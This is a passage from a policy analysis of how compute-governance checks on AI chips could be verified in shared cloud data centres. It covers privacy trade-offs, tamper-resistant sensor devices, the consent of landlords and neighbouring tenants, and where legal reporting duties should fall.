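The most obvious objection is that these checks would expose tenants' secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that a verifier could analyse the data in a small data centre secured by both sides, which would take in a lot of data but release only a short answer, such as "compliant". This should work for a large AI developer with its own security staff, but it would be hard to offer to hundreds of cloud customers, each of which would need a reason to trust a facility it had never seen. Ansari is more sceptical and thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are in tension.

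Added devices could themselves be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues would use simple, open designs that both sides had examined, take a random sample of devices apart, and keep the rest off the internet. Cankaya and colleagues split the optical signal so that the operator can see everything the device sends to the verifier. If a hash covered just one word of an answer, a verifier could hash every possible word and look for a match, so they cover many packets with each hash.

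Old chips are less of a problem for outside devices than for chip-based reporting, because an operator can attach a sensor to an H100 it already owns. The cloud provider would need 60,000 sensors to measure every chip, or 7,500 to measure every server. Baker and colleagues accept that fewer sensors would give less precise results.

### Who has to agree?

In a colocated hall, even a single device may need several companies' permission. The landlord would have to allow cameras in the corridors and list every line that leaves the building. The cloud provider would have to let someone work on its network, which its tenants' contracts might forbid. Even if the neighbour's 45,000 chips were below every threshold, it would have to agree to a device on the cable between the suites.

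Baker and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, because in a treaty the operator may be a government that can give orders to companies on its territory. Under a domestic law, the regulator would have to write the duty to cooperate into the law or make it a condition of a licence. The American export programme makes inspections a licence condition, but a condition on the cloud provider's licence wouldn't bind the neighbour.

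If a check finds a violation, someone has to decide whether the provider or its customer is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that a provider's silence could indicate its involvement. That is reasonable when the provider manages the machines and can see roughly what they are doing, but it would be unfair to a provider that had rented out whole servers and couldn't see inside them. For those rentals, the law would have to put the reporting duty on the tenant, and the provider would hand over the chip count, the network map and the tenant's name.
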